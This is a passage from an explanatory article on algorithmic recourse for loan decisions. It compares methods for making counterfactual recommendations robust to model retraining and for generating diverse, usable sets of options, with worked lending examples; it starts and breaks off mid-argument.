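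A recommendation that every model on the list accepts may still be rejected by the next one. Jabbari compared ORPM with a method that finds the closest point accepted by all of 12 neural networks, then tested both on 50 new networks. On COMPAS, with a budget of 3, each method satisfied all 12 original networks for 92% of people. All 50 new networks accepted ORPM's recommendation for 90% of people, but there was no one for whom all 50 accepted the closest point. The closest jointly accepted point lies on the boundary of at least one network, so it has the same weakness as any closest counterfactual. ORPM uses the whole budget to raise the lowest score, which usually leaves a margin.

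A list can also represent the wider set of models badly. Jabbari compared ORPM with ElliCE by drawing 50 new linear models from an ellipsoid of the kind ElliCE guards against. ORPM did at least as well as ElliCE on four of the six datasets. But on the dataset of 150,000 borrowers, all 50 models accepted ElliCE's recommendation for 99% of people, while no one's ORPM recommendation was accepted by all 50.

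ORPM's convergence guarantee is much weaker than its results. With a loss between 0 and 1, T rounds and an exact search in step 2, the remaining gap to the best outcome is at most 2√(ln n / T). For 24 models, this bound is 0.25 after 200 rounds, and reducing it to Jabbari's target of 0.005 would take about 500,000 rounds. Yet on five of the six datasets, running 1,000 rounds instead of 200 changed the share of valid recommendations in only three of 135 configurations. If the problem isn't convex, the guarantee applies to a random choice among the recommendations produced, which is of little use to someone who has to follow one of them. Even this isn't guaranteed when Jabbari's implementation is used with neural networks, because its search in step 2 may miss the best recommendation.

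### Is a dearer recommendation a safer one?

In a linear model, going further in the recommended direction always increases the margin. Black, Fredrikson and colleagues (2021) show in *Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* that this need not hold for neural networks. A network's decision boundary can consist of many pieces, so a person who moves away from one piece may approach another. They prove that this can happen even in a network with a single hidden layer.

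They also tested the idea on six datasets. For each, they computed recommendations for one network and then trained 100 more with different random starting weights. The table shows their results for credit-card customers in Taiwan, with the size of each recommended change measured as straight-line distance.

| Method | Average cost | Refused by the other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search in a gradually widening radius | 0.75 | 24% |
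| Search that penalises straight-line distance | 2.65 | 72% |
| The same gradient search, followed by Stable Neighbor Search | 2.78 | 11% |
| Search that favours typical data | 2.82 | 53% |
| Autoencoder | 4.24 | 20% |
| Search that penalises straight-line distance, followed by Stable Neighbor Search | 4.68 | 4% |

The three methods with average costs between 2.65 and 2.82 had failure rates of 72%, 11% and 53%. The method with the lowest cost failed less often than two methods whose costs were more than three times as high. Differences in cost explained at most 6% of the variation in failure rates on five of the six datasets, and at most 17% on the sixth.

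These percentages make the evidence against margins look stronger than it is, because part of each person's cost comes from just reaching the boundary, and that part varies from person to person. The theorem and the comparison of methods are better evidence. They show that a recommendation's cost is a poor guide to its safety. Making a recommendation safer can still raise its cost, though. Stable Neighbor Search, the method that Black and colleagues propose, always increased the average cost of the recommendations it started from.

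Their rival explanation is local smoothness. A recommendation should last if the network is confident about it and the network's score changes slowly nearby. They prove that if only the last layer is retrained, smoothness limits how much the slope of the score can change. The slope indicates where the nearby boundary lies, but this bound doesn't directly limit the failure rate.

They also simplify the objective several times to make the search practical. The final version of Stable Neighbor Search looks near an existing counterfactual for the point with the highest average score along the line from an all-zero record to that point. Its low failure rates show that this objective works, but not how much of the effect comes from smoothness and how much from confidence. Hamman and colleagues' results add some support, since their method, T-Rex, also rewards steady scores nearby and made recommendations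 last longer while requiring smaller changes than ROAR.

Defenders of robust optimization can reply that their methods don't use cost as a measure of safety. ROAR, ElliCE and ORPM evaluate a recommendation under the least favourable model, and the extra cost is a result of that. Turbal and colleagues prove that when ElliCE is set to protect against a larger ellipsoid of models, the closest recommendation that does so is always further away. More protection therefore means a higher cost when the search is optimal, but a search that overshoots in an unhelpful direction can raise the cost without adding protection. ROAR's gradient search isn't guaranteed to find the lowest-cost solution to its problem. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps ROAR's framework but proposes a different algorithm.

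This reply is fully convincing only for linear models. For neural networks, the proof applies to distances in the network's last internal layer, and Turbal and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold for distances between the applicants' actual data. Their experiments also include recommendations that were farther away but less safe. On a diabetes dataset, they tested neural-network recommendations against models with slightly altered weights. ElliCE's recommendations had an average distance of 3.22, and every altered model accepted them in 98% of cases. T-Rex's were farther away, at 4.18 on average, but every altered model accepted them in only 94% of cases.

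Whether a recommendation remains valid also depends on how the model changes. On the home-equity data, 83% of T-Rex's recommendations remained valid for every network retrained from a new random start. When Turbal and colleagues instead added random noise to the weights of one network, only 1% remained valid for every version. A lender should therefore choose the margin by testing recommendations against the model changes it expects, and accept the larger changes that this margin requires of applicants.

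### When no attainable change has enough margin

The only attainable route for the applicant on the public pay scale is to pay off $4,000 of card debt and wait a year, which gives a score of 0.1. If every weight moves against the applicant by 0.05, the score falls to −0.2. With errors of 0.25 units in each feature, the failure rate is 34%.

If the bank insists on protection against either risk, its search will find nothing, and it may tell the applicant they have no recourse even though its current model would approve them after a change they could make. Before telling them this, the bank should search again without a margin. If it finds an attainable change, it can recommend that change and state how likely it is to fail.

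Some robust methods account for what people can change. In one of Turbal and colleagues' examples, ElliCE first recommended that a loan applicant change their age. When the researchers held age constant and limited the number of changes, it recommended a smaller loan over a shorter period. But such limits can only remove recommendations from the search. Jabbari notes that there may be no recommendation every model accepts, either because the allowed change is too small or because the models' accepted regions don't overlap, in which case allowing a larger change doesn't help.

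The applicant on the pay scale could get a margin by waiting a second year. With the $4,000 paid off, their score would then be 0.4, and the bank would still approve them if every weight moved against them by 0.05. But they need the loan within a year, so they can't use this option.

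## Generating several different options

Suppose the bank refuses two applicants whose files are identical to our applicant's. One can negotiate a $15,000 raise but has no savings, while the other has a fixed salary and $5,000 in savings. The closest counterfactual for both is to earn $45,000, which helps only the first. If the bank instead tells both that they could earn $45,000 or pay off $4,800 of their card debt, each has an option they can use, and the bank doesn't have to ask about their circumstances. This works only if the options differ in a way that matters to the applicants.

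### What should differ between the options?

Researchers define a "diverse" set of counterfactuals in several ways. *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) reviews 33 methods that return more than one counterfactual and sorts them by what differs between the options. Each definition rests on a different assumption about what the person needs.

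| What differs | Example | Assumed need |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Earn $15,000 more, or repay $4,800 | People differ in what they can do |
| Criteria | One large change, or three smaller ones | People differ in what they want from an option |
| Feature values | An income of $45,000, or one of $105,000 | None that an applicant would recognise |

Options that differ in their criteria help only if people can see the difference. An applicant can see that one option involves fewer changes than another, but not that it is closer to the records of past borrowers. Of the 33 methods, 24 define diversity by differences in feature values. Laugel and colleagues think these differences alone don't meet any need that users have expressed. They may indicate different actions when the designer knows nothing about the user, and they can help a developer debug a model.

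A refused applicant mainly needs different actions, so this is the standard to apply to each of the following procedures.

### Forbidding the previous answer

Random restarts of the 2017 search can't produce variety with the bank's linear model. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, instead reruns an integer program and forbids changes that it has already recommended:

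1. Find the closest counterfactual.
2. For each number that it changed, such as income, forbid changing that number again. For each feature that it moved into a new category, forbid that category but leave the others available.
3. Add these rules one at a time, and drop any rule that would leave the program without a solution.
4. Solve the program again, and stop when it returns the same answer as before.

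For our applicant, the first answer is the $15,000 raise. With income fixed, the second is to repay $4,800 of debt, and with debt fixed as well, the third is to wait four years. Fixing time in the job too would leave no solution, so the method drops that restriction, gets the four-year wait again and stops with three different actions.

The applicant on the public pay scale can repay at most $4,000 and wait at most one year. The first option the method finds is to repay $3,600 and wait a year. Approval requires both changes, so the method has to drop both new rules and stops after one option. This is correct because no other kind of action would work.

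The rules can also exclude useful combinations. An applicant who could get only half the raise and repay only half the debt would qualify with $7,500 more income and $2,400 less debt. The method never lists this option, because it forbids any change in income after the first answer. The bank would find the combination only if it knew the applicant's limits and included them in the action set.

Russell tested the method on the law students from the 2017 experiment, using a logistic regression. The model predicted above-average grades for the first student, who was not black. The method returned three changes that would have lowered the prediction to below average: an exam score of 33.9 instead of 39.0, a grade average of 2.5 instead of 3.1, or being black. A single closest counterfactual would probably have shown only a change in exam score or grades, hiding the model's dependence on race.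 For the student with an exam score of 18.3, the method returned one option, a score of 36.4.

The second test used the home-equity credit data. Many of the 23 features hold either a number or a special code. For example, the time since the last late payment can be a number of months, −7 for "no late payments" or −9 for "no credit-bureau record". Russell's program requires each feature to have either a number or exactly one code, so every answer is a possible record. Trying every combination of codes separately, as Wachter and colleagues did with race, would have taken about four million runs.

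A possible record may still be impossible for the person to reach. One applicant's first option made three changes:

- no late payment on record, although the latest was nine months ago
- no bureau record of how much of their credit limit they use, although they use 89%
- 20 months since the last credit inquiry, instead of none

The applicant can do only the last of these, by waiting. Later options on the list were worse. The eighth and last changed 13 features and required the oldest account to be 803 months old (about 67 years) instead of 88 months. Russell explains that once a group of large changes brings a person almost to the boundary, the program can keep that group in every later answer and just add or remove minor changes. He recommends shortening the list before showing it to applicants.

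This procedure suits linear models with a carefully drawn action set. Khouna, Emine and Ferry (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, find optimal counterfactuals for tree ensembles, which are models that combine many decision trees, under limits on plausibility and permitted changes. They warn that approximate searches can err by different amounts for different people, giving some reasonable advice and others needlessly demanding advice. A lender that uses tree ensembles could add rules like Russell's to an exact search.

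### Generating the whole set at once

DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, chooses all the options together. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the 2017 loss from one counterfactual to a set of k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ. The search minimises

(1/k) Σᵢ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σᵢ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

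The first term is the average prediction loss, where y is the desired decision. The second is the average distance from the person's data x. The third rewards diversity through the determinant of K, a table with one row and one column for each option. The entry for options i and j is

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Identical options have an entry of 1, and options that are far apart have an entry near 0. For three options whose pairwise entries are a, b and c, the determinant is

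det(K) = 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c²

It is 0 if any two options are identical and approaches 1 as all three move apart.

The prediction loss is zero once the model's raw score, before conversion to a probability, is at least 1 on the favourable side. In a logistic model, this corresponds to an approval probability of about 73%. The loss therefore pushes the options past the 50% threshold, which can give them a margin. But the search may produce a smaller margin if that reduces the distance or increases diversity.

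The search starts from random points and runs gradient descent for up to 5,000 steps. A final step simplifies the options by undoing small numerical changes, as long as the model still predicts the desired outcome.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets: census incomes, loans from the online lender LendingClub, German credit records and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. They drew 500 test inputs from each and asked for up to ten options per input. Almost all of DiCE's options for neural networks were valid and distinct. Methods without a diversity term increasingly produced duplicates or invalid options as the number requested grew, and on COMPAS none of them could produce more than six. On LendingClub, the numerical features in DiCE's options were up to eleven times as far apart as in the baselines' options. This extra diversity came with larger changes to the person's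 data.

On linear models, DiCE also produced more valid options than Russell's method, and its options were more diverse. The validity score is the share of the requested options that a method delivers, so stopping early lowers it. Russell's method stops when it runs out of new changes, and stopping there may be more useful to an applicant than offering more variations on the same advice.

The researchers tested the options without human participants, using a simple classifier to imitate someone guessing the model's decisions from them. It assigned each new case the decision of the nearest example, either the original input or one of the options. DiCE's sets usually supported better guesses than LIME, a method that explains a decision by fitting a simple model around it. But sets generated without the diversity term did about as well, so this test is little evidence that the term improves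 understanding.

The examples in Mothilal and colleagues' paper show why diversity needs an action set. For a single 22-year-old woman with a low income, three of the four options changed her marital status to married, and one of those also changed her sex to male. For an African-American defendant who was predicted to reoffend, one option changed only race, to Caucasian. Neither person can use these options as advice, just as the law students could not act on an option that changed their race. Mothilal and colleagues expected users or experts to list the features that must stay fixed.

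Holding features fixed doesn't rule out every infeasible option. In the census data, more than a third of the options that changed education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without making the person older. Mothilal and colleagues filtered these out afterwards. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (Bobek, Bałec and Nalepa, 2026) keeps a joint loss like DiCE's but adds a penalty for breaking relationships between features. The method learns these relationships from data or takes them from an expert. On 140 datasets, it performed as well as existing methods or better. The penalty discourages breaking these relationships but doesn't prevent it, so the options still need a final check.

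Joint optimisation suits models with usable gradients when the designer wants a fixed number of options. It is not guaranteed to find the best set, or to detect when there are fewer useful options than the number requested.

### Why distance doesn't measure different actions

The determinant is higher when options are farther apart, but two distant options can still require the same kind of change. The following table compares four sets of valid options for our applicant. Distance is the sum of absolute differences in the loan model's units.

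| Set of three options | Determinant | Average share of features that differ | Different sets of changed features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $45,000; $4,800 less debt; four more years in the job | 0.92 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Income of $45,000; $46,000; $47,000 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Income of $45,000; $105,000; $180,000 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Income of $45,000; $46,000 and $20 less debt; $47,000, $40 less debt and one more month in the job | 0.06 | 0.89 | 3 |

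In the first set, the distances between the options are 3.9, 5.5 and 6.4, so the off-diagonal entries of K are 1/4.9, 1/6.5 and 1/7.4, or about 0.20, 0.15 and 0.14. The determinant is therefore 1 + 0.008 − 0.084 = 0.92. It is low for the second set, as it should be, because the three raises are nearly identical. But it is highest for the third set, which is useless to anyone who can't get a raise.

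DiCE's distance penalty would be large for incomes of $105,000 and $180,000, so the first set has a lower full loss than the third. But a set that repeats an action can still have a lower full loss than one that doesn't. Suppose the bank replaces the four-year wait in the first set with a raise to $60,000. The determinant falls from 0.92 to 0.80, but the average distance from the applicant's data also falls, from 2.63 to 2.30. With the weights that Mothilal and colleagues used, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, the last two terms of the loss add up to 0.39 for the original set and 0.35 for the new one. The prediction loss is also lower for the new set, because $60,000 is well past the threshold. The search would therefore select two raises and a repayment over three different actions.

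Mothilal and colleagues also reported the share of features on which two options differ, averaged over all pairs. Huge raises don't distort this measure, but it counts small and large differences equally. The fourth set scores highest, although every option in it still requires the applicant to get a raise.

The last column counts the different combinations of features that the options change, which comes closest to counting actions. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) uses this count alongside the share of differing features. A trivial extra change can still make an old option look new, as in the fourth set, so the bank should remove every change that the approval doesn't need before counting. The fourth set then becomes three raises, which count as one combination instead of three.

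Such repetition also occurs in practice. *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues, 2024) compares Alibi-CFRL, a reinforcement learning method, with three search methods from the DiCE software package: random sampling, a genetic algorithm and a lookup of real records. For a 41-year-old in the census data, all five of Alibi-CFRL's options raised capital gains from 2,174 to between 9,349 and 9,539 and lowered the person's age by one or two years. One of the five options from the random search listed no change.

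Yuan and colleagues then checked whether the options left fixed features unchanged, avoided lowering age or education, and raised age whenever education rose. On the census data, only 3.5% of Alibi-CFRL's options met all the conditions, compared with 1%, 0% and 0% for the three DiCE searches. On German credit, where the conditions were different, 91% of Alibi-CFRL's options met them, as did 76% from DiCE's random search, but the other two searches again had 0%. These results show that asking a package for a diverse set doesn't guarantee usable options. They don't test the determinant, because none of the DiCE searches used the gradient method with it.

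### Keeping every good trade-off

Instead of combining distance, simplicity and other aims into one score, a search can keep every option that represents a different compromise. Dandl, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Objective Counterfactual Explanations*, minimise four quantities separately:

- the gap between the model's prediction and the desired range
- the distance from the person's data
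- the number of features changed
- the distance from the nearest real record

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on all four quantities and better on at least one. The options that no other option dominates form the Pareto front. If one option on the front is better than another on one quantity, it is worse on at least one other.

To find the front, Dandl and colleagues use a genetic algorithm:

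1. Create a population of altered versions of the person's data, with a higher chance of changing the features that most affect this person's prediction.
2. Calculate the four quantities for each version and rank the versions by dominance.
3. Keep the best-ranked versions. Among similar ranks, prefer those that differ from the others in both their four quantities and their feature values.
4. Combine and randomly alter the survivors to create new versions, occasionally resetting a feature to the person's original value.
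5. Repeat for a set number of rounds or until the front stops improving.

They tried this on a 22-year-old woman in the German credit data who wanted to borrow 5,951 marks over 48 months. The model gave her a 41% probability of being a good risk, and the target was at least 50%. The search returned 136 options, but only 82 reached the target. All 82 shortened the loan, and 86% of them also changed the amount.

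The bank's loan model shows why a front can contain so many failures and so little variety of action. This example uses only the first three quantities, with distance again the sum of absolute changes. A $10,000 raise leaves the applicant 0.4 points short of approval, but it stays on the front because no option with an equal or smaller change gets closer. Repaying $4,800 would succeed, but it drops off the front because the $15,000 raise dominates it. The raise also succeeds by changing one feature, and its distance is 1.5 instead of 2.4. The repayment can return only if the fourth quantity is included and the repayment produces a record closer to a real one than the raise does.

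This front therefore includes a raise that wouldn't get the loan and leaves out the repayment that the applicant with a fixed salary needs. The preference for varied feature values doesn't prevent this, because it only helps choose among options that the ranking keeps. Dandl and colleagues' method lets the bank recover the repayment by holding income fixed and running the search again.

The method works with any type of model and with both numbers and categories, and users don't have to decide in advance how much weight to give each aim. It suits an analyst who wants to explore how a model behaves, but 82 options are far too many for an applicant. Dandl and colleagues summarised theirs in charts.

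Dandl and several of the same researchers have since built the method into a package for the statistical language R. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025), in *counterfactuals*, argue that a set is more valuable than a single answer because it is more likely to include something that suits the person's unstated preferences. Their package also includes a simpler method that finds records the model already accepts and returns the several closest to the person's. These records are realistic because they are real, but they may all require the same change.

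### Choosing a set when costs are unknown

The bank can also choose options by how well the set would serve people whose circumstances it doesn't know. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* takes this approach. It assumes a range of possible cost functions and looks for the set S that minimises the expected cost of the best option:

expected minimum cost = average over cost functions C of [ min over s in S of C(s) ]

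The method takes the minimum for each person before averaging because each person needs only one option and will choose the one that is easiest for them. Laugel and colleagues class the method among those that vary the criteria, since each cost function represents a different view of what makes an option easy.

Suppose the bank considers three equally likely kinds of applicant and estimates how hard each option would be for them.

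| Applicant | $15,000 raise | $4,800 repayment | Four-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can negotiate pay | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Fixed salary, some savings | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Fixed salary, no savings | 10 | 9 | 4 |

If the bank can show only one option, it should choose the repayment, which has an average cost of 4.7, compared with 5 for the wait and 7 for the raise. If it can show two, the best pair is the repayment and the wait. The costs for the three kinds of applicant are then 3, 2 and 4, for an average of 3. The average is 3.3 for the raise and the wait, and 4 for the raise and the repayment. The best pair leaves out the raise, which is the closest counterfactual. Adding it as a third option lowers the average to 2.3.

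This measure needs no separate reward for diversity. Offering raises to $46,000 and $47,000 alongside the $15,000 raise leaves the expected cost at 7, because neither is the lowest-cost option for any applicant. An option improves the set only if it has a lower cost than all the others for at least one kind of applicant. This criterion is much closer to what an applicant needs than one that rewards a large distance between records.

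The result depends on the assumed costs and on how common each kind of applicant is. If eight in ten applicants could negotiate their pay and the other two groups made up one in ten each, the best pair would be the raise and the wait, with an average cost of 1.7. A set with a low average cost can still serve some people badly. With this mix of applicants, the raise and the repayment have an average cost of only 1.9, but an applicant with neither savings nor a flexible salary still faces a cost of 9. The bank should therefore look at the cost for each group as well as the average.

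Expected minimum cost suits a lender that has evidence about its applicants, for example from a survey or from how earlier applicants chose between options. The lender also needs candidate options, which it could generate with Russell's method. It could then add combinations, such as half a raise and half a repayment, and compare all the sets of the size it wants to show.

### Sampling from favourable outcomes

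Sabu and colleagues start from the records of people with favourable outcomes and look for those that are within reach of the refused applicant. They represent these records as a probability distribution p⁺, then adjust it for each applicant. If x⁻ is the applicant's data, the adjusted probability of a record x is

p⁺(x) × exp(−δ‖x − x⁻‖₁ − ν‖x − x⁻‖₀) / Z

Here ‖x − x⁻‖₁ is the sum of absolute changes, and ‖x − x⁻‖₀ is the number of features changed. The parameters δ (delta) and ν (nu) set how strongly the method prefers smaller and fewer changes, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This adjustment is called exponential tilting.

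In the loan example, the $15,000 raise has a distance of 1.5 and the four-year wait has a distance of 4. Both change one feature, so the penalty for the number of changes is the same. With δ = 1, tilting multiplies the probability of the raise relative to the wait by exp(2.5), or about 12. The two would be equally likely only if, among people with favourable outcomes, the record after the wait were about 12 times as common as the record after the raise.

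The full procedure has five steps:

1. Learn p⁺ from people in the training data who had favourable outcomes. Sabu and colleagues use a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can calculate probabilities exactly.
2. Tilt the distribution towards the applicant's data. Both penalties add up feature by feature, so the circuit can make this adjustment exactly and without retraining.
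3. Remove records that would change a fixed feature or move a feature in a forbidden direction.
4. Draw 10,000 records, then discard those that the model refuses or that break a known causal rule, such as that more education requires a higher age.
5. Group the remaining records into clusters and return the medoid of each cluster, which is the member closest to the others.

The number of clusters, and therefore the number of options, varies from person to person. The method sets this number using the silhouette score, which compares how close each record is to its own cluster with how close it is to the nearest other cluster.

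Sabu and colleagues compared their method with DiCE and two integer-programming methods, LiCE and MIO. LiCE favours records that are likely under a learned distribution, and MIO is the same program without that preference. The following results are for German credit and the dataset of 150,000 borrowers. "People served" means the share who received at least one valid and permitted option. Distance is the MAD-weighted sum of absolute changes. A lower improbability score means the options look more like the records of people with favourable outcomes.

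| Data and method | People served | Options per person | Different sets of changed features | Average distance | Improbability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit, DiCE | 0.6% | 5.0 | 5.0 | 17.1 | 36.9 |
| German credit, LiCE | 99.1% | 10.0 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 22.4 |
| German credit, MIO | 99.1% | 10.0 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| German credit, sampling | 100% | 3.5 | 3.4 | 9.2 | 19.5 |
| 150,000 borrowers, DiCE | 100% | 6.4 | 4.8 | 14.0 | 12.8 |
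| 150,000 borrowers, LiCE | 100% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 10.9 |
| 150,000 borrowers, MIO | 100% | 10.0 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 18.8 |
| 150,000 borrowers, sampling | 100% | 2.7 | 1.8 | 12.2 | 9.7 |

On German credit, only 0.4% of DiCE's options respected the limits on what could change, and its other figures for that dataset are based on the one person it served. On the census data, DiCE served 60% of people, while sampling served 100%. LiCE returned ten options, but they nearly always changed the same features.

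Sabu and colleagues conclude that sampling offers the best overall balance, but a lender that cares most about small changes has good reason to prefer MIO. On both credit datasets, MIO offered more than twice as many different sets of changed features as sampling while requiring less than a third as much change. Some of those sets may differ only by minor extra changes, which the count doesn't measure. Sampling consistently returns realistic and permitted options, and realism is its clear advantage over MIO. But the improbability score used to measure realism comes from the same distribution that sampling draws from, which favours sampling.

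The clustering step also discards many kinds of action. As the researchers increased the number of samples from 125 to 16,000, they found more sets of changed features, but the method returned about the same number of options. On the German credit dataset, the share of these sets that reached the applicant fell from 21.7% to 1.3%. A lender could keep more of the useful variety by removing unnecessary changes from the samples, grouping them by the features they still change, and picking one record from each group.

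Stronger tilting brings the options closer but can leave some people with none. On the census data, raising δ from 0.6 to 4 reduced the average distance from 13.4 to 9.7, but the share of people who got at least one option fell from 100% to 58%. This happens because stronger tilting concentrates the samples around the applicant's current data, where the model's output is still a refusal. A lender should therefore run an exact search for anyone left without an option.

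Sampling suits lenders that want realistic options and have enough records of favourable outcomes to learn a good distribution. It works with any type of classifier, since it only has to run the samples through the classifier. Producing the options for one person took less than a second on a laptop.

### Checking a set before sending it

Whichever method produced the options, the bank can judge the set in the following order:

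1. **Validity.** Discard any option that the current model refuses at the values in the letter, and record the margins of the rest. This would remove the $10,000 raise from the trade-off front.
2. **Permitted actions.** Compare every change with the action set, including its direction, its size and the time it takes. Check for linked changes too, such as a degree that requires several years. For the 41-year-old in the census data, this step would remove all five of Alibi-CFRL's options, because nobody can get younger.
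3. **Duplicates.** Restore each changed feature to its original value if the option still has the required margin without that change. Then merge options that ask for the same thing in different amounts, and normally keep the least demanding one.
4. **Distinct actions.** Count what the person would actually have to do. Moving to a better-paid job is one action, although it changes two features. Asking the current employer for a raise is a different action, even though it also changes income.
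5. **Cost of the best option.** For each plausible kind of applicant, find the cheapest option in the set. Report the average, the highest of these costs and the share of applicants for whom every option is impossible. If a group has no usable option, search again within that group's limits before adding more variations for people who already have one.

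## When a set of options is more reliable than one

Suppose the bank offers an applicant three options, each with a 40% chance of being attainable. If the three are independent, the probability that none is attainable is 0.6³ = 0.216, so there is a 78% chance that at least one is. If the options are either all attainable or all unattainable, that chance stays at 40%, and adding more options of the same kind doesn't raise it.

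Options tend to fail together when they depend on the same thing. An applicant who loses their job can't get a raise, has less money to pay off the card and stops building up time with their employer. When the options suit different people, a set is more likely to include an attainable one than if the options were independent. Suppose four in ten applicants can get a raise, another four can repay their debt, and the last two can wait, as can two of the others. Each option is then attainable for 40% of applicants, and everyone has at least one. A bank can estimate how many applicants have an attainable option by asking them which ones they could carry out and counting those who name at least one.

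### More options and larger margins solve different problems

An attainable option helps only if the bank still accepts the applicant who carries it out. In the following table, whether the applicant can attain one of the three options is independent of whether they can attain the others. After the bank retrains its model, an option on the decision boundary has a 50% chance of acceptance, and an option with a margin beyond the boundary has a 95% chance.

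| Advice | At least one option attainable | Chosen option still accepted | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One option on the boundary | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Three options on the boundary | 78% | 50% | 39% |
| One option with a margin | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Three options with margins | 78% | 95% | 74% |

Adding options improves only the first probability, and adding a margin improves only the second. In practice, a margin makes some options harder to attain, so the last two rows are somewhat optimistic.

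The third column concerns the applicant's chosen option, because people usually know before they start which changes they can make, but learn which changes a new model accepts only when they reapply. If they have spent a year paying off a credit card by then, it doesn't help that the new model would have accepted a raise instead.

### Retraining can invalidate several options at once

The table below shows how two retrained models score the loan applicant's three single changes. In the first model, the income weight falls from 0.8 to 0.75. In the second, it falls to 0.7, but the constant rises from −2.4 to −2.1.

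| Option | Current model | Income weight 0.75 | Income weight 0.7, constant −2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 raise | 0 | −0.225 | −0.15 |
| $4,800 repayment | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Four-year wait | 0 | −0.15 | 0 |

With an income weight of 0.75, the bank refuses all three options, including the two that leave income unchanged, because the applicant's existing $30,000 now counts for less. With the other model, it refuses only the raise. The set therefore protects the applicant only against the second update. Adding more boundary options can't protect against every update, because if the bank lowers only the constant, all of them fall short by the same amount.

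Most updates are somewhere in between. Suppose retraining changes the three weights by independent, normally distributed amounts with a mean of zero and equal standard deviations, and leaves the constant unchanged. Each boundary option then fails half the time. All three fail together in about 35% of updates, compared with 12.5% if their failures were independent. An option's score changes by the sum of each weight's change multiplied by the option's value for that feature. Since the options share most of the applicant's data, their scores tend to rise and fall together.

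*Counterfactual Plans under Distributional Ambiguity* (Bui, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2022) counts a set of options as valid after a model update only if the new model accepts every option. This is the right standard for a lender that doesn't know which option the applicant will choose. To measure how safe a set is under a linear model, the paper divides each option's average score across possible future models by the standard deviation of that score, then takes the lowest ratio in the set. The next table applies this measure to three options with margins, assuming that each weight varies independently around its current value with a standard deviation of 0.05.

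| Option | Margin | Standard deviation of score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 raise | 0.4 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| $6,000 repayment | 0.3 | 0.16 | 1.9 |
| Six-year wait | 0.6 | 0.41 | 1.5 |

The set's safety is 1.4, the safety of its weakest option, the raise. Repaying the whole card is the safest option even though it has the smallest margin, because changes in the debt weight do not affect someone who owes nothing. So giving every option the same margin would not make them equally safe.

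Bui and colleagues' method, COPA, adds this ratio to a search that also rewards closeness and diversity, and it measures diversity with the same determinant as DiCE. They compared COPA with DiCE on the credit, business-loan and student data from the ROAR experiments. For each dataset, they used a logistic regression to generate 100 sets of five options. They then tested the sets on 1,000 models trained on random halves of the corrected credit data, the later business loans or the other school's student records. The percentages show how often a model accepted all five options in a set.

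| Method | German credit | Business loans | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 99.6% | 80.1% | 40.8% |
| DiCE, then three of the five options adjusted | 99.9% | 94.5% | 75.7% |
| COPA, with three different settings | 99.7–100% | 100% | 100% |

The adjustment in the second row moved each of the three options by at most 0.1. On the student data, this increased the average distance from the original input by less than 1% but nearly doubled the share of sets that survived. COPA's options for students were 20–30% further away than DiCE's and less diverse. On the business loans, they were closer and more diverse, so a safer set doesn't always have to be further away or less diverse. The results don't include how often at least one option survived, so a lender can't use them to judge how well a set works as a hedge.

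Bui and colleagues also calculate a lower bound on the probability that a whole set will survive. For DiCE's sets of options on the business loans, the bound averaged 94.6%, but only 80.1% of the sets survived. They had retrained the model on portions of the old data to estimate how much its weights might vary, and the real change was larger. A lender should base this estimate on its own past updates.

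### Giving similar people similar advice

A set of options can also solve a problem that occurs when the model stays the same, which is that nearly identical applicants can have very different closest counterfactuals. Suppose two applicants each earn $30,000 and owe $6,000. The first has been in the job for 2.29 years and the second for 2.31 years, about a week longer. The small decision tree from earlier approves people who earn at least $42,000 and owe at most $5,000, and approves people with lower incomes after four years in the job. Changing income and debt has a distance of 1.7 units for both applicants, while waiting has a distance of 1.71 for the first and 1.69 for the second. The first applicant's closest counterfactual is therefore to earn $12,000 more and repay $1,000, and the second's is to wait 20 months.

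Such jumps are hard to justify to applicants, and a dishonest lender could exploit them. Jiang and colleagues cite a study showing that someone can train a neural network so that people outside a protected group always get easier recourse than people inside it.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that, in general, no method that returns a single explanation can ensure that the explanation always supports recourse and also changes only slightly when the person's data change slightly. A better search therefore can't remove the jumps between explanations. The result covers counterfactuals, and the paper suggests returning a set of explanations as one way around it.

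*Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity* (Leofante and Potyka, 2023) illustrates the problem with a model that refuses everyone inside a circle and accepts everyone outside it. Two people just either side of the centre have their closest counterfactuals at opposite edges, a diameter apart, however similar they are. The same problem arises wherever two routes to acceptance are almost equally short. It doesn't arise with the bank's linear model when distance is the sum of absolute changes and incomes can rise freely, because a raise is then the shortest route for every refused applicant.

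Their remedy is to return every counterfactual whose distance is at most ε (epsilon) more than the shortest. If two refused people are less than ε/2 apart, each person's set then contains the other's closest counterfactual. To see why, let c₁ be the closest counterfactual for person x₁, and let D₁ and D₂ be the shortest distances for x₁ and x₂. Since the two people are less than ε/2 apart, D₁ is less than D₂ + ε/2, so

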